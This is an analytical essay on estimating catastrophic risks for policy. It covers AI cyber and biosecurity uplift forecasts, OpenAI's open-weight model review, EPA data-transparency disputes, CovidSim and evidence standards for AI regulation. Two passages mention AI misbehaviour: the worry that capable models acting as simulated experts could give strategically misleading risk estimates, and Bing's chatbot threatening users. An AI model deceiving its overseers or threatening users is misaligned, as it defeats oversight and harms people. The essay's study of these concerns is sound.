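Next they estimate what AI changes. They can't observe this directly, so they use hacking benchmarks (sets of test tasks) as a stand-in. Each expert imagines an AI model that can solve every task up to a certain difficulty, then re-estimates each figure for attackers who have that model. The expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies in that range. The experts then discuss and revise their answers.

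Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, each expert had to give 50 such estimates, which took weeks. For the other eight scenarios, the team simulated experts by asking Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists. A human expert then checked the results for implausible figures.

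The calculation at the end is simple. With invented numbers, it might look like this.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups attacking | 20 | 30 |
| Attempts per group each year | 30 | 40 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 10% | 15% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $12 million | $36 million |

For each run, the computer picks one expert at random and draws every figure from that expert's ranges instead of using single values. If the expert is pessimistic about everything, the figures are therefore pessimistic throughout the run.

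High guesses have a strong influence on the average. For quantities with no natural ceiling, such as attempts per year, the method uses a distribution whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6.

If the expert's best guess for the most likely value is 20 and the limits are 10 and 90, the mean is 30, which is 50% higher.

The models showed higher expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios when attackers had the best AI of October 2025. In the other two, espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI seemed to lower the losses. The simulated experts reasoned that clumsy tools would get in a skilled attacker's way. They also gave narrower ranges than the ones for attackers without AI, which pulled the averages down and accounted for part of the apparent reduction.

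In the ransomware scenario, human and simulated experts gave fairly similar probabilities, differing by 6 per cent on average. They disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers, for which the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70 per cent lower. The humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, but they argue that publishing them is still worthwhile because experts can see exactly where they disagree. Their own comparison supports this. Anyone who wants to settle the difference now knows to collect data on how many groups attack and how often, rather than argue further about the chance of each stage.

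It's hard to say whether the totals are too high or too low. The models assume that attackers get past an AI company's safeguards and that defenders don't improve, which pushes the estimates up. But they leave out entirely new kinds of attack and don't model extreme losses separately, which pushes the estimates down. The Lewis committee had the same difficulty with the first big reactor study.

### What the modellers haven't solved

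The method in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses broad bands instead of exact probabilities. An assessor goes through what an AI system can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of society it could affect, and traces how each could lead to harm. The assessor then chooses a likelihood band and a severity band, each covering roughly a factor of ten, and records the evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

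When the evidence is this thin, probability bands reflect the uncertainty better than decimals do, and they may be good enough for deciding which danger to study first. Like the IPCC's phrases for rare events, they are less useful when the threshold for a decision falls inside a single band.

The workshop that Jackson and colleagues reported in September 2026 reached a similar view about matching a model to its use. Because any set of scenarios covers only some of the possible harms, many present models probably give a lower bound on the risk. That may be enough for ranking safeguards, and two models with very different totals can both be useful if they rank the safeguards the same way. But a lower bound can't show that an AI system is safe, which is what a company wants to show before a release.

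A more detailed model won't necessarily give a better estimate. With poor data, small changes in the assumptions can reverse a model's conclusions, and each added step requires another guess. Participants also disagreed about using AI to simulate experts. Simulated experts are cheap, and few human experts know both AI and a field such as virology. But a company would then be using AI to estimate the danger of AI, and Jackson and colleagues worry that more capable models might give strategically misleading answers. Officials may distrust such estimates even if they are accurate.

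The workshop favoured sharing a risk model's broad findings widely, but its detailed scenarios, structure and numbers only with trusted technical bodies. It also suggested testing single steps in controlled trials, since nobody can test the whole chain. Biologists have already run one such trial, and forecasters had predicted its result.

### A forecast that events overtook

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. Its paper *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the panel's estimates under various conditions, which is closer to what an official needs than a single probability.

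| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

In the last two rows, the policy of safeguards and screening cuts the risk by 0.85 percentage points, which would save at least 850 lives a year on average (0.0085 × 100,000). A government could compare that with the policy's cost.

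The size of the epidemic matters as much as its probability. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimated that AI help for a lone attacker might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15 to 1 per cent, which is also a rise of 0.85 percentage points. But it put the extra deaths at 12,000 a year, valued at about $100 billion, which implies an average epidemic of about 1.4 million deaths. Two analysts who agree on the probability could therefore differ by a factor of fourteen on the value of a precaution.

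Most of the panel thought AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey, in a test the institute ran with the biosecurity group SecureBio. If the forecasts are taken literally, the median expert's estimate should then have risen from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent.

Later in 2025 the institute surveyed another 77 forecasters, and *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the results. Their median estimate for a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3 per cent, with the middle half of answers running from 0.005 to 1 per cent. The comparison is rough because these were different people answering a slightly different question. But it suggests that experts are bad at predicting what they will believe after a test is passed.

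The same forecasters also predicted the result of a trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had AI models from mid-2025.

| Novices completing all three main tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 12% | 27% |
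| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The first panel underestimated how soon AI would pass a written test, and the second overestimated how much AI would help people in the laboratory. A high benchmark score evidently translates into less help with producing a working virus than many experts thought. The trial is too small to show how much less. Its percentages represent about five successes in one group and four in the other, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. AI models have also improved a great deal since.

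The result changed opinions only slightly. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The forecasters said they would roughly double their estimate if a future trial found a success rate of 25 per cent with AI and 5 per cent without. Parry and colleagues also found that opinions moved closer together. Some of this convergence may be due to learning, but the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the result.

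If DNA screening were cheap, most of these differences wouldn't matter to a government considering it. Even if the government cut the panel's estimated benefit to a fifth, it would still expect screening to save 170 lives a year. The same figures would be far too uncertain to settle whether a government should halt AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest against costly policies, as they say, and much weaker against cheap ones.

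### What developers have to estimate

The European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, asks developers of the most advanced models to estimate their systemic risks and to model how harm could occur. According to Jackson and colleagues, it calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and experts don't agree on what the state of the art is. The Code also doesn't require numerical estimates. Developers may give a probability distribution, a matrix or a verbal score such as "moderate".

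AI companies' safety frameworks mostly use words to set thresholds for what a model can do, such as giving "meaningful uplift" to somebody making a biological weapon, and don't set an acceptable probability of harm. US aviation regulators require failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. A manufacturer can miss that target by a measurable amount, but outsiders have little to check when an AI company calls its model's risk "low".

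Outsiders can still review how a company tests a model's capabilities. In August 2025 OpenAI released two gpt-oss models with open weights, so anyone could download and alter them. Because it couldn't take them back, it tried to find out before the release what a malicious user could do with them. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, then tested it.

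OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, to review this method. According to OpenAI's published documentation for the models, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked most urgent. For example, it added training data on fixing failed laboratory procedures and replaced an outdated virology test.

OpenAI also explained why it had declined the reviewers' other three urgent recommendations. The first was to let the model make many attempts at each task and keep the best. OpenAI did this for only some tests, because earlier experiments had shown little gain. The second was to stop counting one test of laboratory knowledge towards its risk threshold, because the test covered real troubleshooting poorly. OpenAI said that dropping the test would leave a gap, and it didn't want to change its criteria just before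 a release. The third was to compare open and closed models over time, which OpenAI thought would reveal little in such a fast-moving field.

These are specific answers that another expert could dispute, and the review improved the tests before OpenAI made a decision it couldn't reverse. But the reviewers advised on a measurement of capability, and OpenAI published no probability of harm. It concluded that even the maliciously trained model was weaker than o3, which it had rated below its "high" threshold for biological risk. Yet o3 had matched the top virologists, a result that the median expert on the institute's panel had linked to a fivefold rise in the risk of an epidemic.

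## When does criticism of a method stall action?

OpenAI's reviewers raised their objections early enough for the company to act on them before it released its models. Critics can also attack a method, or complain that they aren't allowed to see it, to delay a decision. Decision makers and critics then tend to disagree about whether the objections are stalling or good science. Asking whether an objection could change the decision avoids this dispute, because the answer doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

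### Two studies of dirty air

A long American dispute began with two studies of air pollution. Researchers at Harvard followed 8,111 adults in six cities for 14 to 16 years and found that the death rate was 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. A second study used American Cancer Society data on 552,138 adults and found a gap of 17 per cent. In 1997 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied partly on these results to set new limits on fine particles in the air.

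Some members of Congress and others insisted that the raw data be made public because federal money had helped pay for them. The researchers had promised confidentiality to the people they studied, so Harvard and the cancer society asked the Health Effects Institute to organise an independent check. The institute typically gets half its money from the EPA and half from companies that make or sell vehicles and engines.

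The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) describes how the reanalysis was organised. An expert panel chose the analysts by competition, and a board that included interested parties advised on which questions to ask. A separate panel reviewed the results. The analysts audited the confidential data and repeated the original calculations. They got 28 per cent instead of 26 for the first study, and 18 instead of 17 for the second.

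They then tried other models, some of which weakened the link between particles and deaths. The link shrank when they allowed for neighbouring cities having similar pollution and death rates, and again when they included sulphur dioxide, another pollutant. They concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible.

The complaint that the data were secret turned out not to matter to the decision, because a pollution limit that is worth its cost at 26 per cent is also worth it at 28. The finding about sulphur dioxide, which could matter to a regulator choosing which pollutant to cut first, came from people who had been given the data and a list of agreed questions.

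### The EPA's transparency rule

The reanalysis did not end the campaign against what conservatives and industry groups called "secret science". In April 2018 the EPA, under President Trump, proposed to ensure that the data behind its most important regulatory science were public so that others could check them. The proposal focused on dose-response data, which show how much harm a given exposure does. In March 2020 the agency extended the plan to all kinds of data and models, and asked for comments on whether to exclude key studies whose data outsiders could not check or to give them less weight.

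The final version, EPA's *Strengthening Transparency in Pivotal Science Underlying Significant Regulatory Actions* (2021), appeared on 6 January and was much narrower. It covered only dose-response data and took the second option. A study with confidential data could still receive full weight if independent experts had restricted access to the data, and the EPA's administrator could grant exemptions.

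Supporters argued that outside experts would catch errors and test other assumptions if they had the data. Some cited EPA rules that they said had relied on incorrect data. The agency also had evidence that researchers often fail to share data. One team checked 1,072 articles in journals with data-sharing policies and found that the share with available data averaged 35 per cent, ranging from 0 to 83 per cent between journals. Andrew Wheeler, the EPA administrator, told a virtual forum that the agency could check results and still protect personal information, The Washington Times (2021) reported.

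Critics replied that much of the best evidence on pollution comes from medical records that researchers may not release, and that data from older studies may no longer exist in a usable form. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group that sued over the rule, called it the "Censored Science Rule". Its article *EPA Wipes Trump-Era Censored Science Rule from the Books* says the EPA would have had to restrict its use of rigorous, peer-reviewed research even where privacy law forbade releasing the data. Other commenters saw little sign of a widespread problem and suspected that the rule was meant to weaken regulation.

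The final rule answered some of this. The Health Effects Institute's arrangement would probably have satisfied it, since independent experts had restricted access to the data. But the rule still let officials mark a study down when nobody had found anything wrong with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a study with open data finds that a pollutant raises deaths by 10 per cent, and an equally good study with confidential data finds 26 per cent. With equal weights the estimate is 18 per cent. If officials give the confidential study a quarter of the weight of the other, the estimate is

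(10 + 0.25 × 26) ÷ 1.25 = 13.2 per cent.

If a new limit is worth its cost only when the estimated risk is above 15 per cent, the government drops it when the estimate is lower. Being unable to see a study's data is a reason to widen the uncertainty in both directions, but giving confidential studies less weight moves the estimate in one direction, which depends on which studies happen to be confidential.

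The courts never ruled on any of this. The EPA had based the rule entirely on its power to manage its internal affairs, and had made it effective on the day of publication. On 27 January 2021 Judge Brian Morris held that the rule was substantive and so could not take effect at once, according to JURIST's *Federal judge delays implementation of last-minute Trump Administration EPA rule* (2021). That ruling removed the legal basis the agency had claimed. The EPA, by then under President Biden, asked the court to strike the rule down, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana (2021) did so on 1 February.

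The idea came back in Trump's second term, when he signed an order called "Restoring Gold Standard Science" in May 2025. It lists nine principles for research that federal agencies carry out or use, and the first two are that the research should be reproducible and transparent. According to EPA's *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2026), the agency has since proposed changes to how it assesses the risks of chemicals already in use, partly to fit the order.

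In January 2026 the EPA also used uncertainty as a reason to drop an estimate. In 2024 it had proposed tighter limits on new power plant turbines and valued the long-term health benefits at up to $670 million. It gave no such figure for the final rule. The agency said its usual approach had given the public a "false sense of precision", according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*. A spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that the EPA was still considering health effects but had stopped putting a money value on them.

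The law professor Dan Farber, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Move to Mute Air Rule Health Costs Eases Deregulation*, thought it arbitrary to respond to uncertainty by removing the benefits from the analysis. His objection holds for a rule that costs 100 million and has benefits somewhere between 200 and 600 million. The uncertainty is large, but the benefits exceed the cost across the whole range, so leaving them out would reverse the decision.

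### The Covid model's code

On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London led by Neil Ferguson published Report 9, which used a computer simulation called CovidSim and suggested that up to half a million people in Britain could die of Covid if the government did nothing. The government announced a lockdown a week later. In *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) say the model played an important part in moving British policy from herd immunity to suppressing the virus.

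The team had not published the code. A revised version was online by 6 May, when the software researcher Derek Jones asked a mailing list for people to review it. In *Accuracy of COVID modeling code*, Jones (2020) mentions having had little luck finding reviewers for earlier models. The lockdown was about six weeks old by 6 May, so criticism of the code could not have delayed it, but could still affect how long people would tolerate it.

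Software engineers called the code "horrible" and "a buggy mess", according to Nature's *Critiqued coronavirus simulation gets thumbs up from code-checking efforts* (2020). One writer, quoted in the blog post *So the real scandal is*, complained that the original code was undocumented, 13 years old and written for influenza, and that the team had released only a heavily revised version. The same writer attacked Ferguson's track record. In 2009 the British government, drawing on Ferguson's advice, had given 65,000 deaths as a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for swine flu, which then killed 457 people. This comparison is weak evidence about the accuracy of either model, because a worst case is not a forecast.

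Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge researcher, then reran the revised code for Codecheck, a project that tests whether published results are reproducible. The project issued its certificate on 29 May (CODECHECK, 2020). According to the University of Cambridge, most of the differences from Report 9 were under 5 per cent, though Eglen did not review the epidemiology. Edeling and colleagues later obtained the original code and reproduced Report 9 exactly, but only in one cloud-computing system. Their attempts on a Linux machine failed. The software was fragile, as the engineers had said, but it produced the published numbers.

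A more serious question was whether the inputs were right. Edeling and colleagues ran the current version of the model 3,000 times for each of two scenarios, varying 19 uncertain inputs. In the stricter scenario, Report 9 had predicted 8,700 deaths. Their average was almost double that, and the highest runs gave five or six times as many. Even these forecasts were too low compared with the deaths Britain recorded. A preprint, *Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9*, finds that the model would have forecast the epidemic well if the team had assumed the virus spread faster from the start.

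The table sets the main objections against the decisions they could have changed.

| Objection | What later checks found | Decision it could change |
|---|---|---|
| The code was badly written | Reruns matched, mostly within 5% | None |
| The inputs were uncertain | Likely deaths were higher than published | None; it strengthened the case for acting |
| Closing schools might not save lives | In some reruns it raised total deaths | Which measures to use |
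| The model counted only Covid deaths | No rerun could settle this | How strict the lockdown should be, and how long |

The third objection came from a University of Edinburgh team that used the Imperial code. University of Edinburgh's *Shutting schools increases Covid-19 deaths, study finds* quotes the physicist Graeme Ackland, who led the work, as recommending more focus on shielding elderly and vulnerable people. Imperial College London's *BMJ study confirms Imperial COVID-19 projections* reports that the same study found that, without a vaccine, none of the proposed strategies for only slowing the epidemic would have kept deaths below 200,000. So a critic could use the published code to argue for different measures, but the results did not support doing nothing.

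The last objection was potentially the most important. The Edinburgh researchers said that they too had left out every other consequence of the lockdown. Anyone arguing that the lockdown did more harm than good needed evidence about schooling, jobs and other illnesses, and the quality of the code was irrelevant to that argument.

Withholding the code let critics add concealment to their other complaints about the model, as the missing section of the 1975 reactor study had done. But a government that insisted on an independent check before acting would have waited 74 days for Codecheck's certificate, in an epidemic that was doubling every few days. The team could have published its untidy code in March and let people check it while ministers acted.

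### The argument over evidence in AI policy

Nobody can yet check an AI catastrophe model against recorded deaths, so the argument in AI policy is about how much evidence a government needs before it acts. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that the risks behind a "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence. The investor Martin Casado went further, arguing that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand the marginal risk of AI, meaning the risk it adds to that of other computer systems.

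Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025 that such standards can stop governments from ever getting the evidence. Developers control much of it and have reasons not to share it. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Companies also have reason not to write dangers down, and Casper and colleagues quote a legal guide warning them that an opposing lawyer can use the documents in court.

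Casper and colleagues base their main argument on a distinction between two types of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning the release of certain models. Process regulation governs how they go about it, for example by making them register models, assess risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that limited evidence can be a fair reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to go ahead with process regulation, because the reports would supply the missing evidence.

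The test of decision-relevance explains most of this. A precaution is worth its cost when

probability × share of the risk it removes × loss > cost.

Take a loss of 500 billion and two invented precautions.

| Precaution | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Worth it above a probability of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | 10 million | 1% | 0.2% |
| Licensing of models | 5 billion | 20% | 5% |

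Suppose an analyst puts the probability at 8 per cent and a critic shows that 2 per cent is more reasonable. The lower figure is too low to justify licensing but still high enough to justify the reporting duty. Lawmakers who drop both because the estimate was "unreliable" have rejected the reporting duty over an objection that applies only to licensing.

This shows only that weak evidence is a poor reason to postpone a cheap rule. For weak evidence to be a reason to adopt one, the reports must also contain something useful, and companies could file bland documents from which regulators would learn very little. Casper and colleagues would address this by giving regulators the unredacted versions and letting courts compare one developer's documents with another's.

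They also make a less convincing argument from history. They print quotations about AI beside similar ones from opponents of action on tobacco and climate change, and invite readers to guess which is which. The resemblance is striking, but people can use the same words to dismiss a well-established danger, and be wrong, or a doubtful one, and be right. They also point out that five of the seventeen authors of the 2024 article had undisclosed ties to companies, including Meta. Its authors should have disclosed these ties, which are a good reason to check the article's argument carefully but don't show that it is mistaken.

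Casper and colleagues answer two objections to their proposals. The first is that reporting duties are a burden, and they reply that the leading developers have already promised to do much of the work. The second is that the reports will lead to stricter laws later. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which is what evidence-based policy means. That seems right in principle, but a company could still reasonably worry that lawmakers will react to one alarming report and ignore many unremarkable ones.

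By the summer of 2025 the two camps' positions were close. Bommasani and nineteen co-authors argued in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*) that evidence should inform policy and that policy should in turn produce evidence. The co-authors included the three leaders of the expert report that Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. In February 2025 Casper and colleagues had listed 15 process rules that governments could adopt, and found that the United States had adopted only one, a government AI institute. That September, California's SB 53 added at least three more for large developers: published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

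It is still disputed how much evidence an expensive rule needs when waiting for that evidence could be dangerous. The 2024 article argues for a high standard, while Casper and colleagues point out that the Space Shuttle had a record of successful launches before Challenger broke up. Neither side has said what probability of catastrophe would justify a rule such as licensing, so neither can say which objections to an estimate matter.

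Opponents of new federal AI laws in 2026 relied less on a lack of evidence, at least in the best-reported exchanges. David Sacks's complaint about a threshold of 10^25 FLOP was a reason to amend Anthropic's draft bill rather than abandon it. Senator Ernst's point about China, if correct, would be a reason to oppose any American limit, regardless of the risk estimates.

A demand for open data could still hinder AI rules. As with the air pollution studies, outsiders can read the conclusion of METR's assessment of Anthropic but cannot reproduce it. A federal agency relying on the assessment would struggle to meet the first two principles of the 2025 order. Companies could then weaken the case for regulating them by redacting more.

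### Procedures that limit stalling

Agreeing on the method beforehand has the best record of keeping criticism from stalling action. American nuclear regulators settled how to build a reactor risk model before they saw any plant's result, and the Health Effects Institute took advice on its questions before it chose its analyses. The institute's reanalysis took about two years, but it did not delay the EPA, which had already set its limits. The main weakness is that people can keep disputing a method after they lose the argument. Eighteen years after the reanalysis, the EPA itself proposed the transparency rule. AI has no agreed method to start from, although *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that one of the field's largest research conferences build agreement.

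Publishing the assumptions that would reverse the decision shows critics which ones are worth disputing. CovidSim has 940 inputs, but Edeling and colleagues found that just three explained about half to two-thirds of the variation in predicted deaths: how far social distancing cut contacts, how long it took to isolate cases, and how long people were infected before they became infectious. Disputing one of the hundreds of others was probably a waste of time. The ranking can still be challenged, because the Imperial team helped choose which inputs to test.

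The EPA's 2018 proposal would have required the agency to show how its results changed under alternative assumptions. That requirement would have been more useful than much of the rest of the proposal, but the agency's summary of the final rule does not mention it. There is no direct evidence that publishing a list of assumptions speeds up decisions, and the "linchpin assumption" in the American intelligence report on Iran gave the report's opponents something to quote.

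A fixed comment period gives critics a limited time to respond. California's expert group took three months to get from its draft to its final report, and SB 53 became law soon afterwards. The EPA's transparency rule took 32 months from first proposal to final version, because the agency extended the first comment period, held a hearing, published a second proposal and collected comments again. American Action Forum's *EPA Transparency at the End of the Tunnel* treats this as a case study in how public comments can improve a rule, and the final version was more workable. But the delay left the rule to a new administration that didn't want it, and the EPA lost in court over its attempt to skip the usual 30-day wait before a rule takes effect. A deadline limits stalling only if the agency keeps to it, and agencies have good legal reasons not to rush.

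**Rules triggered by a set observation** let people who disagree about a forecast agree on what to do if something happens. Report 9 modelled a policy of this type, in which the government would close schools and impose social distancing when new intensive-care cases passed 60 a week, and lift both when they fell below 15. Another version used triggers of 400 and 300. Edeling and colleagues found far fewer predicted deaths with the lower triggers, though the forecast was also more uncertain relative to its size. This simulation shows that such a rule could work if people followed it, but not whether a government would.

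A trigger also shifts the dispute from the forecast to the measurement. Hospitals can count their intensive-care patients, which leaves little to dispute. Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling of research progress as a trigger, which is much harder to measure, as the company's disagreement with Cotra showed. A trigger in an AI law would work better if it were based on something outsiders can count, such as reported incidents of a defined severity, though some of the harm would already have happened by then.
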